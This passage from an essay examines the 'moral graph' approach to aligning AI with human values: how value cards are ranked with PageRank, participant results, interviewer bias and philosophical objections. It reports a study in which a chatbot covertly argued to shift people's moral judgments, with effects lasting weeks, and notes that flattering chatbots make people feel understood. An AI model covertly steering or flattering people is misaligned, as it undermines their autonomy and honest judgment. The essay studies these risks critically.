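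When most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*. To find the best-supported values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that is itself well supported:

$$R(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{L(u)}$$

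Here N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose values P and Q each have an arrow to A, and A has one to D. A simple count ranks A above D, because A has two incoming arrows and D has one. PageRank ranks D first, with about 0.41 to A's 0.34 when the four scores add up to 1, because A's score counts toward D's.

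Strength of feeling does not affect this calculation. A "yes" counts the same from a passionate participant as from a bored one, so people with a lot at stake gain influence only if others recognise their values as wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues see some evidence that this happens. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one value on one question, and the 60 interviews produced 20 different values. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would probably count as experienced too, since she had once expected to have an abortion. Yet her card ranked below "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider the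 girl's relationship with her faith and her conscience, leaving much more of the decision to the girl than "Don't do it" did.

### What the participants thought

The participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. People whose first reply was a slogan were as likely as anyone else to feel that their values expressed what they cared about.

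Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. The paper describes this as 89% thinking the final graph was fair, but participants weren't asked to judge the whole graph.

The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret. The Meaning Alignment Institute's team dropped only two of 71 possible arrows because people disagreed about the direction, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, its earlier report on the same trial. But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If people tend to approve of a well-told story, the arrows partly reflect which value GPT-4 presented as wiser, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They could test for this by showing half the participants a story that moves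 between the same two values in the opposite direction. If most people in both groups called the change a gain in wisdom, the story would be affecting their answers more than the values were.

Participants were also about as likely to pick a card as wise for their question when it came from one of the other two questions (38.3%) as when it came from their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are so general that they apply equally to advice about an abortion and advice about homework.

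Nobody in the trial used a chatbot trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some people disliked. The researchers also left the study of deliberate manipulation for later work. Faking a personal story is harder than repeating a slogan, but a campaign could give its members a story to tell the interviewer and a list of changes to approve.

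### What researchers have built since

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model from 2024, labels parts of its answers with the values that inspired them. Its developers trained it on artificial conversations rather than on the 500 participants' judgments, so it isn't a test of whether the participants' moral graph would improve a chatbot.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the approach to markets and governments. They want AI systems and institutions to use *thick models of value*, which record why people value something as well as what they choose. For example, they propose AI agents that would buy services for many consumers and pay suppliers according to how much those consumers benefited. In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was recruiting testers for a social app as part of its research on such agents. Edelman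 and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and leave open whether the moral graph would work for larger and more diverse populations.

Other researchers have used reflective conversations to learn what a single person wants. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a chatbot helps users put their values into words and asks them to comment on selected examples. A language model then uses these answers to judge new cases on the user's behalf. In two domains, this approach captured individual preferences more accurately than the methods the researchers compared it with. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them.

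### Where reflection leads, and who leads it

Brandt's test assumes that vividly picturing the facts has one definite effect on what a person wants. The philosopher David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be pictured in many ways, with different effects. David Sobel (1994) raised a similar problem about order, since someone who tried out two lives to compare them might react differently to the second because of the first. The same person could then end up with any of several sets of desires, all equally well informed. Edelman and colleagues add that someone has to decide what counts as full information, which already requires a judgment about what matters.

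The moral graph avoids part of this problem because participants judge only the next step. A parent can recognise that curiosity works better than discipline without knowing what a perfectly wise parent would think. But a long series of small improvements could still lead to strange values. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists this as one of the risks it would have to rule out before letting a highly capable AI extend the graph.

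The values people settle on may also depend on who guides them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Without telling them, the researchers instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Ratings that started above 5 fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Those that started below 5 rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out another explanation, that extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer again.

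In the moral graph interviews, GPT-4 was instructed to clarify people's values, not to change them, but an interviewer can influence people without being told to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns after they interacted with language models. Questions about the woman's own life may have had a similar effect in the abortion interview. Replacing the chatbot with other people wouldn't guarantee neutrality either, since mock juries usually raised their awards after discussion.

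Reflection may also favour people who are good at explaining themselves. The chatbot reduces this advantage by writing every card, so hesitant participants get the same fluent prose as articulate ones. But some values suit its format better than others. "Do what the Bible says" is a rule, so the chatbot looks for a value behind it, while "help her explore her options" needs little rewording. Some of the influence that articulate people have at a town meeting may therefore pass to whoever designs the interview. The researchers could check their transcripts to see whether people who wrote longer or more polished answers got higher-ranked cards.

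### What a feeling had noticed

Careful thought can make people dismiss a feeling that was right. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) used the episode to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a person's moral principles. If an interviewer had asked Huck which value was wiser, he would have wrongly chosen his principles over his sympathy.

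Thinking about reasons can also lead people to make worse choices in small matters. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who first had to analyse their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster than the other students did, and were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

A defender of informed preferences could reply that Huck hadn't reflected enough. He had grown up among people who told him that slavery was right, and with fuller reflection he would have treated his sympathy as evidence about Jim. Values cards can include such evidence, since many list feelings to pay attention to, but the interview has to record the right ones. The woman who answered the abortion question had talked about being scared and worried, but her card mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, words she never used. The card may have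 come from another participant, because the software reused an existing card when it found a close match. It left out her fear, which might have helped ChatGPT understand a girl in the same position.

### Finding values or making them

Interviewers can only uncover a value that the person already has. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two ways people can answer a question without a stable preference. Someone with a *non-attitude* has no opinion but answers anyway. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

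The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same chatbot answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, including a reply to "Hello" that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers don't measure how often people lack a stable preference.

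Reflection should help more with constructed preferences than with non-attitudes. If a score depends on whether balance or evasiveness comes to mind, an interview that brings up both could make the score more stable. If a person has no view, an interview can't uncover one, though the interviewer may supply one.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is worded differently, fits with the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person does. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed each participant only once, so they can't tell whether the cards would pass these tests. In the trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, but people could say this whether they had discovered a value they already held or acquired a new one. Feeling well represented is also weak evidence, because people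 feel understood by chatbots that flatter them, and this one repeatedly thanked the woman for sharing.

A better test would be to interview the same people again a few weeks later, with a different chatbot and opening question. If most of them arrived at the same value as before, the interviews would probably be recording values people already held. If they arrived at different values and endorsed both, the interviews would be helping to create the values they recorded.

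Taylor thought people do some of both. In his view, putting a vague sense of what matters into words partly shapes it, but some descriptions are still more faithful to it than others. When the woman said her faith had matured, she may have been both describing a change and deciding what it meant to her. Values that people form this way can still be their own and deserve weight. But if an interview helps form them, the people who write its questions have some influence over what others come to value.
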